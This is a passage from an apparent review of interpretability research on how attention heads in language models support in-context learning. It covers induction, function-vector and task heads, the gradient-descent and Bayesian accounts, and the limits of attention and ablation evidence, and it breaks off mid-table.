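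Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found the same three stages in smaller models and measured how much the symbolic induction heads' outputs depend on the particular words in the prompt. Patching these outputs from a ten-example prompt into a one-example prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on ABA patterns to 83%, whether or not the two prompts shared any words. In Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B, patching from a prompt with different words had only 69% and 52% of the effect of patching from one with shared words.

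The later stages can also work without any examples. With only the query in the prompt, Gemma followed the ABA rule 1% of the time. Patching in the outputs of seven symbolic induction heads and nine retrieval heads from a ten-example prompt raised this to 56%. Adding examples mostly strengthened the effect of the same heads, by up to eight times between one example and ten.

Some networks learn the task without dividing it this way. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers the size of GPT-2 Small only on such patterns. The models developed symbol abstraction heads, but neither of the other two kinds. Instead, the residual stream at the end of the prompt held the two query words in separate directions, and later layers rotated these according to the rule so that the correct word reached the output.

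Li and Webb also replaced the average internal signal for ABA with the one for ABB and counted how often the model switched to the other rule's answer. When the models first reached 95% accuracy, those with a vocabulary of 50 tokens never switched, while those with 500 or more almost always did. Varied data apparently makes memorising particular tokens less useful. A network without attention switched every time, so a network can represent an abstract rule without attention heads.

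### Labels as collection points

Another approach looks at the positions in a few-shot prompt. In a demonstration such as "a dull film: negative", the label comes last, so its position can take in information from the whole example. *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes that early layers gather each example's information at its label and that later layers read it from there.

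They tested this on four text classification tasks. When they prevented label words from attending to earlier text in the first five layers of GPT2-XL and GPT-J, the models' predictions changed substantially. Doing the same in the last five layers had little effect, as did blocking random other words. In later layers, the attention from the end of the prompt to each label also predicted the model's answer fairly well. A label the model chose had received more attention than one it rejected almost 80% of the time.

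This second finding is only a correlation. Wang and colleagues could reduce the demonstrations to stored label vectors, which made the model 1.8 times faster with little loss of performance. That is better evidence that labels hold most of what the model needs. However, their analysis combines all heads in a layer, so it identifies important positions but not important heads.

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) developed the idea for tasks with many possible answers, such as naming capitals. They traced which positions in the prompt must exchange information for Gemma 2 2B to do the task. They cut a connection by replacing the key and value vectors that one position supplies to another with vectors from a prompt of random words.

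In the simplest circuit, information flows from each demonstration's input to its output, and from all the outputs and the query to the end of the prompt. With only these connections, the model kept at least 85% of its accuracy on three of five tasks, but less than 60% on capitals and on capitalising words. The model also needed connections between demonstrations, mostly from each input to the next and from each output to the next. With these added and ten demonstrations in the prompt, the circuits recovered at least 90% of the accuracy on every task. The same circuits also did this in the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2.

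The connections between demonstrations mainly carry the type of item, for example that the outputs are cities. They matter more when the demonstrations are ambiguous. "Put" has the same form in the present and past tense, so the pair "put: put" could also be an example of copying. When seven of the ten demonstrations in a past-tense prompt were ambiguous, the full model scored 95%, but the simplest circuit scored only 56%. Adding a fuller set of connections between positions raised the circuit's score to 90%.

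In patching experiments, replacing what the end of the prompt reads from the ambiguous examples made little difference. Replacing what it reads from the clear examples with versions computed without any ambiguous examples present drastically reduced accuracy. This suggests that the model doesn't reinterpret the ambiguous examples in light of the clear ones, but apparently needs information about the ambiguous examples in its representations of the clear ones to override the ambiguous ones.

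The circuit also explains why shuffling the answers sometimes barely lowers accuracy. When the end of the prompt received information from mismatched pairs such as "France: London", the model failed on four of the five tasks. It kept over 90% of its accuracy on the fifth, matching athletes to their sports, because it used only the types of input and output for that task.

The top function vector heads mostly lie on the connections from the outputs to the end of the prompt, so this circuit describes how their input is produced. They don't seem to select the demonstrations most like the query. When Bakalova and colleagues replaced the query or key vectors for these connections with those from other prompts of the same task, accuracy hardly changed. Literal induction on the separators could still contribute, since an induction head at the last colon would attend to all the answers that followed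 earlier colons.

### Finding the possible answers and choosing one

An induction head that attends to every label would make all of them more likely, which narrows the answer to the set of labels without selecting one. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) uses this difference to distinguish task-recognition heads, which promote the whole set of labels, from task-learning heads, which promote the right label over the others.

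Each label has a vector in the unembedding matrix, and together these vectors span a small subspace of the residual stream. The task-recognition score is the length of the part of a head's output $a$ that lies in this subspace. The task-learning score measures how directly that part points from the wrong labels to the right one. With two labels, whose vectors are $r_+$ for the right one and $r_-$ for the wrong one, the scores are

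$$\text{TR} = \lVert \operatorname{Proj}(a) \rVert, \qquad \text{TL} = \frac{a \cdot (r_+ - r_-)}{\lVert \operatorname{Proj}(a) \rVert}$$

Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions, with $r_+ = (1, 0, 0)$ and $r_- = (0, 1, 0)$. A head that writes (3, 3, 1) has a task-recognition score of $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.2$ and a task-learning score of 0, because it raises both labels equally. A head that writes (1, −1, 4) scores 1.4 on both measures, which is the maximum task-learning score in this example. The first head moves the residual stream towards the label subspace, and the second rotates it within the subspace towards the right label. A head that writes (0.01, −0.01, 4) would get the same task-learning score as the second head, because the score ignores the size of the effect.

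The researchers ablated the top 3% of each kind in six models, using seven classification datasets and eight demonstrations per prompt. The intact Llama 3 8B almost always answered with one of the labels. Without its task-recognition heads, it did so only about 20% of the time, so its accuracy could be no higher than that. Removing task-learning heads reduced accuracy by about 30% but the share of valid labels by only about 10%, so the model still usually chose a label, though more often the wrong one.

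Yang, Cho and Inoue scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, which left nothing to learn about how texts relate to labels, and found that removing task-learning heads then had little effect. Removing task-recognition heads had little effect when they replaced labels such as "negative" with arbitrary ones such as "0". They take both results as evidence that the two functions are independent. But a head that identifies possible answers from the demonstrations should be just as useful when the answers are digits, so the second result suggests that task-recognition heads are partly tied to particular label words.

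Which kind of head helps more also depends on the task. In classification, adding the outputs of task-recognition heads to prompts without demonstrations restored most of the few-shot accuracy, and task-learning heads helped less. Task-learning heads helped more with writing film reviews with a given sentiment, a task that has no fixed set of answers.

### How many kinds of head are there?

The selection tests differ in the prompts they use and in what they measure:

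| Name | Test prompts | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | repeated random tokens | attention to the token after the earlier match |
| Semantic induction | ordinary sentences | direct boost to a related word |
| Concept induction | a repeated word of several tokens | causal effect on the word's second token |
| Symbolic induction | ABA and ABB patterns | causal effect on the rule followed |
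| Function vector | few-shot prompts with shuffled answers | causal effect on the right answer |
| Task recognition | classification prompts | size of the direct effect on all labels |
| Task learning | classification prompts | preference for the right label |

There is good evidence that attention heads do at least three different jobs: copying the next token, carrying the meaning of a word, and carrying the task or rule. The translation experiments show that intervening on these jobs has different effects. But the jobs may share heads. In both Llama models that Feucht and colleagues tested, the head with the highest concept copying score also had the highest function vector score, although the two scores were only weakly correlated overall.

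Symbolic induction heads and function vector heads are the most likely pair to be the same heads under two names. Yang, Campbell and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the two scores across the heads of Llama 3 70B, compared with 0.13 between symbolic and literal induction scores. They conclude that symbolic induction heads produce function vectors. But they calculated the function vector scores on the same ABA and ABB patterns as the symbolic induction scores. Both tests also patch heads at the end of the prompt and measure the effect on the answer, so a high correlation is unsurprising. It doesn't show that these heads also produce the function vectors for tasks such as naming antonyms or capitals.

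Wessel tested the claim more directly in Gemma 2 2B. The test built a function vector for each rule from 29 heads of the circuit, multiplied it by 25 and added it to prompts that contained only the query. If the vector does the symbolic induction heads' job, the model should no longer need those heads. It should still need the retrieval heads, which turn the predicted role into a word:

| Rule | Query only | With vector | With vector, symbolic induction heads removed | With vector, retrieval heads removed |
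|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | 1% | 86% | 65% | 13% |
| ABB | 11% | 89% | 89% | 29% |

The vector fully replaced the symbolic induction heads for the ABB pattern and partly replaced them for ABA. This supports the idea that function vectors and symbolic induction heads supply the same kind of signal, at least for these patterns.

Task-recognition heads overlap strongly with literal induction heads. In Llama 3 8B, the top 10% of induction heads ranked on average around the top 20% for task recognition, but only around the top 50% for task learning. This would be expected if induction heads attend to the labels after earlier colons and make all of those labels more likely. Some task-recognition heads may also be function vector heads, since both can make a model do a task without demonstrations, but this shared effect is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the heads would be.

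Heads with similar descriptions can also be different heads. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts in which every sum is one too high, and found heads that write "add one" into the residual stream at the equals sign. None of these were among the function vector heads, although their work sounds similar. A list of function vector heads from one group of tasks may therefore miss heads that do a similar job in another.

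The answer also depends on how many heads a researcher counts. Opiełka and colleagues found almost no overlap between the highest-ranked function vector heads and concept vector heads. But in Llama 3.1 8B, the top 100 of each kind had 28 heads in common, compared with about ten expected by chance.

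## Do attention heads carry out a learning algorithm?

The heads described so far find something in the prompt and pass on a copy or a summary of it. Some researchers think attention can also fit a small statistical model to the demonstrations as the network reads them. The network's weights stay fixed, but its intermediate results act like a second set of weights fitted to the task in the prompt.

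von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, worked out the simplest case, which is linear regression. Each demonstration pairs an input vector $x_i$ with a number $y_i$, and the aim is to find weights $W$ that bring $Wx_i$ close to $y_i$. The usual loss for $N$ examples is

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_i (y_i - W x_i)^2$$

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With learning rate $\eta$, one step changes them by

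$$\Delta W = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_i (y_i - W x_i)\, x_i^\top$$

If the weights start at zero, the term $Wx_i$ disappears and the new weights are $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$. Their prediction for the query $x_q$ is

$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, (x_i \cdot x_q)$$

A linear attention head, which leaves out the softmax, computes the same sum if it uses the inputs as key vectors, the labels as value vectors and $x_q$ as the query vector. It gives the prediction that the updated weights would give, without computing those weights.

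For example, a prompt might contain two demonstrations, $x_1 = (1, 0)$ with $y_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = (0, 1)$ with $y_2 = -1$, and the query $(0.5, 0.5)$. With $\eta/N = 1$, the prediction is $2 \times 0.5 + (-1) \times 0.5 = 0.5$. The implicit weights are $(2, -1)$, which fit both examples exactly. One step is enough because the inputs are perpendicular and have length one. If the prompt contained the first example twice and $\eta/N$ stayed at 1, the prediction would be 1.5, although the correct function would be the same. Correcting this takes several smaller steps, which a deeper network could perform one layer at a time.

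### Do trained networks find this solution?

*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) emphasises that a network able to run an algorithm may never learn to do so. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks, each with ten examples. Its loss matched that of one gradient step with the best learning rate. Its weights matched those the researchers had worked out by hand, apart from a difference in scale. The layer's predictions also agreed with those from the hand-derived weights on inputs larger than any in training, though both did worse there.

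Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues instead that transformers learn a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. So even for linear regression, researchers disagree about which algorithm trained transformers run. The match with gradient descent was also weaker when the networks had softmax attention and normalisation, as language models do.

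The derivation assumes that each position holds both an input and its label, but in a real prompt these are separate tokens. When von Oswald and colleagues separated them, a two-layer network learned to match one gradient step rather than two. Its first layer apparently joined each input to the neighbouring label, which left only the second layer for the regression. The induction circuit divides the work in the same way, with a previous-token head preparing the positions that a later head searches.

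Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that induction could be a special case of learning by gradient descent. If each input is a one-hot token and its label is the next token, the product $x_i \cdot x_q$ is 1 when the earlier token matches the current one and 0 otherwise. The sum therefore counts how often each token followed an earlier match.

### Softmax attention as a weighted average

With the softmax restored, the head divides by the total of its weights, so its output is an average of the labels. Statisticians call this kernel regression:

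$$\hat y = \frac{\sum_i K(x_q, x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_i K(x_q, x_i)}$$

The kernel $K$ measures how similar two inputs are. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) explains that ordinary attention is kernel regression with an exponential kernel, $K(q, k) = e^{q \cdot k/\sqrt{d}}$.

In the example above, the query $(0.5, 0.5)$ is equally similar to both inputs, so the average is again 0.5. But if we ignore the factor $\sqrt{d}$, the query $(2, 0)$ gives the two examples weights of 0.88 and 0.12, for a prediction of 1.64, while the linear model predicts 4. A weighted average can't fall outside the range of the examples' labels. If the scores are much larger, nearly all the weight goes to the most similar example, and the head carries out the nearest-neighbour method that Olsson and colleagues saw in induction heads.

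Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, looked for kernel regression in GPT-J, using film reviews labelled positive or negative. For each head, they averaged the demonstrations' labels, weighted by the head's attention, and compared the result with the model's answer. For some heads in layers 16 to 21, this average matched the model's answer up to 89.2% of the time and the true label up to 86.4%.

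The match is less impressive than it looks. GPT-J was right on 89.6% of the reviews. With two labels, a head that is right on 86.4% would agree with GPT-J on about 79% even if their errors were unrelated. These are also the best results among 448 heads, and the researchers did not test whether changing a head's attention changed the answer. Earlier layers may already have computed each review's sentiment, which would make the comparison easy.

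An average of labels also can't explain abstractive tasks. No weighting of the labels "Athens" and "Beijing" produces "Cairo", so other components would have to supply it. Han and colleagues accept that their account doesn't explain why models are sensitive to the order of the demonstrations or why they often tolerate random labels.

### Heads that count

Text often allows several continuations, and a good prediction should reflect how common each one is. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues studied such predictions in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) using Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. They mostly used two or three different tokens and drew new random probabilities for every sequence, so a model had to estimate them from the context.

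Suppose the sequence so far is A B A C A B C A. The earlier As were followed by B twice and C once. The best estimate depends on the prior, meaning how likely each set of probabilities was before the sequence began. If all were equally likely, the best estimate for token $j$ is

$$p(j) = \frac{c_j + 1}{n + k}$$

where $c_j$ is how often $j$ followed the current token, $n$ is the total number of such cases and $k$ is the number of different tokens. Here $n$ and $k$ are both 3:

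| Next token | Times it followed A | Plain share | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| B | 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| C | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

An induction head that divides its attention equally among the three matches gives each token a weight equal to the share of matches it followed. Edelman and colleagues found that two-layer transformers without MLPs learned such heads, which they call statistical induction heads, and came close to the best possible predictions.

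The models first gave every token the same probability, then predicted whichever tokens were common in the sequence. In the example, that favours A, which makes up half the sequence but has never followed another A. The models then switched rapidly to the right method. When the researchers changed the data so that overall frequencies were no longer useful, the models learned the right method faster, so the simpler strategy had apparently delayed it. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that these models had unlimited training data and that the study didn't examine how well they cope with a different prior.

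Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, used sequences with more structure. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from an artificial language, generated by a random machine that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol with each move. In a transformer with eight layers and one head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to the previous token. Together they can supply each position with the two tokens before it. The head in layer 5 then attended to tokens that had followed the same two-token sequence as the current one:

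$$[A][B][C] \dots [A][B] \rightarrow [C]$$

The researchers call this an n-gram head, after the old language models that count sequences of $n$ tokens. The head did not seem to favour tokens that the machine had produced from the same hidden state, which one might expect it to do if the transformer had inferred how the machine operates.

The predictions of a 12-layer transformer also looked more like counting. On a scale where 0 means identical predictions and 1 means no overlap, they were 0.21 from simple three-token counts, 0.31 from a standard algorithm that tries to reconstruct the machine, and 0.36 from the true probabilities. The closest match, at 0.16, was a small network trained to combine counts for sequences of one, two and three tokens.

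This evidence shows only a resemblance, since the researchers didn't ablate the heads. When they added fixed n-gram heads to language models with 340 million parameters, perplexity on ordinary text fell by up to 6.7%. Such heads are therefore useful for natural language, but this result doesn't show that ordinary language models develop them.

### Blending long and short matches

Longer matches are more informative but rarer. Classical language models handled this by smoothing, which combines counts for long and short sequences and reserves some probability for tokens not yet seen. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, July 2026) showed that an induction circuit can do much the same.

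In their construction, first-layer heads copy the last few tokens into each position. A second-layer head then counts how many of the tokens before an earlier position $s$ match the current context. If this overlap is $o_s$, the head predicts token $m$ with probability

$$p(m) = \frac{\sum_{s:\,x_s = m} e^{\beta o_s}}{\sum_s e^{\beta o_s}}$$

The number $\beta$ controls how strongly the head prefers longer matches. Suppose the head compares two tokens and each match multiplies the weight by ten, which means $\beta \approx 2.3$. The context contains one full match, followed by C, three half matches, each followed by D, and 20 positions with no match, followed by other tokens:

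| Next token | Weight | Probability | Probability without the full match |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 × 100 | 67% | 0% |
| D | 3 × 10 | 20% | 60% |
| Others | 20 × 1 | 13% | 40% |

When there is no full match, the head relies on the half matches without a separate rule. Katz back-off, a classical method, switches to shorter sequences in this situation. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing always mixes sequences of different lengths in fixed proportions, whereas the head's proportions depend on which matches the context contains. The head can also use matches with gaps, where an older token is the same but the latest one differs.

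A special token at the start of the text can provide the other kind of smoothing. In the earlier sequence of As, Bs and Cs, suppose the start token receives as much attention as three full matches and its value vector is an even mix of the three tokens. This adds one to each count, so the head outputs the best estimates of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. Attention to the start token had almost no effect on the output in the heads that Elhage and colleagues studied, but here it changes the head's estimates.

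D'Angelo and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences with five different tokens, where the next token depends on the previous two. Models without a start token learned to use partial matches. When partial matches carried no information, models with a start token attended mainly to full matches and the start token. When contexts ending in the same token tended to have similar continuations, these models also used partial matches, giving more weight to a match on the latest token. A standard two-layer transformer with MLPs learned the same mechanism. The researchers fixed the start token's vector at a neutral value, which may make this kind of smoothing easier to learn than in a language model.

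Scherlis's test with idealised attention patterns had already given some sign that induction heads in language models use longer matches too.

### Do language models learn by gradient descent?

Most of this evidence comes from small models trained on the same kind of task they were tested on. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that such experiments show what transformers can do, but not what a model trained on ordinary text does.

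They gave the language model LLaMA-7B up to eight demonstrations in its prompt and compared it with a version fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, meaning that its weights were changed by gradient descent. The ten most likely next tokens often differed between the two versions. They overlapped more between two prompts that had the same demonstrations in different orders. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave only 42% accuracy at classifying news articles, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%.

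The order of examples affects in-context learning in language models, but it doesn't affect a gradient step that averages over all the examples. One reply is that tokens in a language model can't attend to later tokens. In that case, according to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), the theory predicts a form of gradient descent that updates after each example, so order can matter. Shen and colleagues tested fine-tuning methods of this kind and found them still much less sensitive to order than in-context learning.

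They also object that the hand-built solution needs matrices that are almost entirely zeros, unlike those in LLaMA. This objection is weaker because, as von Oswald and colleagues note, only certain products of the matrices have to match those in the hand-built solution, and many different matrices have the same product.

A more general problem with these comparisons is that "gradient descent" refers to two different claims. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) separates the claim that a language model in effect fine-tunes itself from the claim that attention fits a much smaller model inside the network. Fine-tuning LLaMA tests only the first claim. Shen and colleagues also tried updating single value matrices and found a similar mismatch, but they couldn't search every part of the network for a smaller model.

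The main evidence for self-fine-tuning came from a 2023 study by Dai and others, who found that demonstrations and fine-tuning changed a model's internal activity in similar ways. Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison with untrained networks, which can't learn in context. On five datasets, the average similarity between changes in attention outputs was 0.09 for both trained and untrained networks, where 1 would mean the changes had the same direction. For attention patterns, it was 0.22 for trained networks and 0.15 for untrained ones, so some of that similarity may be real.

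In-context learning and fine-tuning can also be expected to match poorly because their layers depend on each other differently. When a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, but in fine-tuning the change to a layer also depends on the layers after it. A version of gradient descent without this dependence resembled in-context learning more closely on most datasets, although the similarity remained low.

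Newer models show the same difference. In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) compared in-context learning with fine-tuning in Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models and found that internal activity differed most in the middle layers. They then trained models to imitate the activity that demonstrations produce, and afterward fine-tuned them in the usual way. With four examples of a sentiment task, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 65.2% to 90.4%, compared with 85.4% for demonstrations in the prompt. Demonstrations evidently produce useful internal activity that ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples does not.

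### An exact equivalence that explains less than it seems to

Some recent work takes a more abstract approach. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that adding demonstrations has exactly the same effect on a transformer layer's output as a certain change to its MLP weights. In the simplest version, let $a$ be what attention passes to the MLP without the demonstrations, $a + \delta$ what it passes with them, and $W$ the MLP's first weight matrix. The equivalent change is

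$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\, a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

Applying the new weights to the old input gives $(W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa + W\delta = W(a + \delta)$, the same result as applying the old weights to the new input.

This holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network, so it can't explain why trained models learn well from demonstrations. Dherin and colleagues say that the model never computes this change. They also describe the effect of successive tokens as steps of gradient descent, but acknowledge that any series of changes fits this description if one chooses the loss to suit. Under the usual linear attention assumptions, suitable weights do turn the loss into ordinary regression loss. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result but leaves models trained on language for future work.

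The dispute was still open in 2026. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, studied prompts that contain earlier answers with scores. They proved that attention can combine the answers and scores much as a reinforcement learning algorithm would, but the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. In several language models, attention weights correlated strongly with the scores, but the same correlation would appear in a model that simply attends to high-scoring answers.

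A better argument for the gradient-descent view is that it led to a correct prediction about a real language model. Dong and colleagues used the theory of linear attention to predict that a single task vector would fail on tasks that run in both directions, and it did fail in Llama. This suggests that simplified models capture something about how language models combine demonstrations, but it is far from showing that language models minimise a loss as they process a prompt. The direct comparisons make it unlikely that they do anything close to fine-tuning.

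### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, describe in-context learning without reference to any part of the network. A typical document keeps to one subject and style, so a model that predicts text well has to infer these from what it has read so far. Given a few-shot prompt, it infers in the same way what the demonstrations have in common. If $\theta$ stands for a possible task, the prediction is

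$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_\theta p(\text{answer} \mid \theta, \text{query})\; p(\theta \mid \text{demonstrations})$$

Suppose the task is either to name a country's capital or to name its largest city, and both are equally likely at first. The pair "Greece: Athens" fits both. "China: Beijing" fits capitals much better, since the largest city is Shanghai. If "Beijing" has a probability of 90% under the capitals task and 10% under the other, the probability of the capitals task rises to 90%. For the query "Turkey:", the model should then give "Ankara" a probability of about 90% and "Istanbul" about 10%.

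The Bayesian account describes what a model computes but leaves open which parts compute it. On an artificial dataset, Xie and colleagues found in-context learning both in transformers and in LSTMs, an older kind of network without attention heads. Since networks without these heads can also learn in context, evidence for Bayesian inference isn't evidence for or against the role of any particular head.

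The Markov chain experiments show how both kinds of account can be true of one model. The formula $(c_j + 1)/(n + k)$ is the Bayesian answer when all sets of probabilities are equally likely in advance. Statistical induction heads come close to this answer by finding earlier matches and averaging what followed them. In the version with a start token, the matches supply the evidence and the start token supplies the prior. Under assumptions taken mostly from Xie and colleagues, Han and colleagues proved that Bayesian predictions approach a form of kernel regression as the number of demonstrations grows, up to an error that depends on how the task differs from the training data. One attention layer could compute this regression if earlier layers represented the inputs suitably.

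Explaining how a model falls short of ideal Bayesian prediction still requires an account of what its heads do. Akyürek and colleagues note that, for the artificial languages, no efficient way to compute the exact Bayesian prediction is known in general. Their transformers seem to have used smoothed counts instead, which explains errors that Bayes' rule alone would not predict.

The two accounts also need different tests. If a model infers that the task is to name capitals, function vector heads might carry that conclusion to the end of the prompt, and ablating them could show whether they do. A negative result would not rule out the Bayesian account, because some other component might carry the conclusion. To test the Bayesian account, researchers have to compare a model's predictions with those that follow from a known prior. They can do this for artificial data, where they choose the prior,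 but it is much harder for a model trained on ordinary text.

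## How far can experiments on single heads be trusted?

Researchers judge an attention head mostly by where it attends and by what happens when they remove it or replace its output. Both kinds of evidence can mislead, and some of the disagreement about induction heads may come from the measurements rather than the models.

### Attention and influence

The induction score is an average of attention weights, and researchers were arguing about what such weights mean before anyone had described an induction head. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested recurrent networks, an older type that reads a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. They reasoned that if attention explained a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should give a different prediction. Neither expectation held reliably.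 The rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance averaged between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset. For one negative film review, the network attended to "waste", but very different weights that favoured "was" gave the same prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that no working model had produced those alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them and searched for a new set for each review. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to attend differently while making the same predictions. The resulting weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had, and they usually carried less information than the originals. On film reviews, a simpler network scored 0.91 out of 1 when it had to use the original weights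 and 0.70 when it had to use the alternative ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention can explain a prediction without being the only explanation.

Neither paper tested transformers. There, the equation for a head's output shows directly why weights can mislead. Each position contributes its attention weight multiplied by the vector $W_O W_V x_j$, so the length of that vector matters as much as the weight. Suppose a head attends to two positions:

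| Position | Attention weight | Length of vector | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 2.0 |

The second position gets a ninth of the attention but contributes more than twice as much. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) uses these values for the second position to make the same point.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured both the attention weights and the lengths of the vectors they multiply in BERT, an early transformer. Many of BERT's heads give large weights to a special token that separates two passages. But the more attention a head gave this token, the shorter the token's vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the token contributed little to the head's output. Something similar happens in induction heads that attend to the start of the text when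 they find no match.

Even a long contribution may point in a direction that doesn't affect the answer. A position can also hold much more information than its own token. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated "a" in a text about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The head apparently responds to places that don't belong together, which nobody could guess from the two tokens.

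A high induction score shows where a head attends on random tokens, but little else. Evidence from attention is much stronger when researchers change the attention pattern and measure the effect on the model's answers, as Crosbie and Shutova did by blocking heads from attending to earlier matches.

### When later components make up for a missing head

Ablation measures effects directly, but the rest of the network may respond to the removal. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers from a seven-billion-parameter model while it completed 1,209 factual statements. They compared each layer's *direct effect*, which is what it adds to the logit of the model's preferred token, with its *total effect*, which is the change in that logit when the layer's output is replaced. For most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although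 one would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output.

Two responses accounted for the difference. In the examples examined closely, a later attention layer contributed more when an earlier one was missing. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the preferred token, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

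Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single heads on ordinary text, in models from several families. They define self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that doesn't show up as a loss:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributed 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head, and sometimes the logit ended up higher than before the head was removed.

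Part of this repair happens without any other head or MLP, because the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length before the unembedding. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, of which one head supplies 0.5, and removing the head makes everything else 2% larger. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough.

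A small ablation effect shows that the model can do without a head, but the head may still contribute a good deal in the intact model. Yin and Steinhardt found that removing pure induction heads hurts few-shot accuracy no more than removing random ones. If later components compensated for the removal, induction heads could appear unimportant in this test even though the intact model regularly uses them.

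Rushing and Nanda offer some reassurance. Self-repair was incomplete on average, and a few components matter so much more than the rest that even a substantial underestimate of their effects would seldom hide them. They also observed informally that models don't seem to compensate for the loss of previous-token heads and induction heads. Consistent with this, Bajaj and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B could no longer copy lists of letters after they removed 50 induction heads. But this shows only that nothing else could take over copying, and other components may be better able to take over tasks such as naming a capital or an antonym.

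### Heads that work against the right answer

In three Pythia models, Wang found some heads that support the right answer and others that suppress it, which shows how a group of heads can have a small net effect while its members have large ones. The experiments, published in June 2026, used two artificial tasks. Each prompt has four demonstrations, each a pair of numbers from 0 to 7 labelled A or B, followed by a query pair. For instance, if A means a sum above 7, "3,5" gets A and "1,2" gets B. In the threshold task, the rule is one of four: the first number is above 3, the second is above 3, the sum is above 7, or the numbers are equal. In the divisibility task, the label depends on whether the sum is divisible by a particular number (2, 3, 5 or 7). The model has to infer the rule from the demonstrations.

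The study measured how strongly a model favours the right label $y_+$ over the wrong one $y_-$:

$$R = \log p(y_+) - \log p(y_-)$$

It first selected 20 to 30 candidate heads per model and task, mostly by their direct contribution to this difference. It then compared pairs of prompts with the same query but different rules behind the demonstrations, and replaced one head's direct contribution in the second prompt with that from the first. Heads were called "writers" if this moved $R$ towards its value in the first prompt by at least 5% of the gap between the two prompts' values, and "cancellers" if it moved $R$ away by at least 5%. Across the six combinations of model and task, 54 heads counted as writers and 27 as cancellers, but these totals include some heads more than once because each task was counted separately.

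Wang then set the outputs of each group to zero on 500 new prompts. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the average change in $R$ in brackets:

| Task and model | Intact | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, 410M | 54.6 | 49.4 (−0.25) | 61.4 (+0.29) | 57.6 (0.00) |
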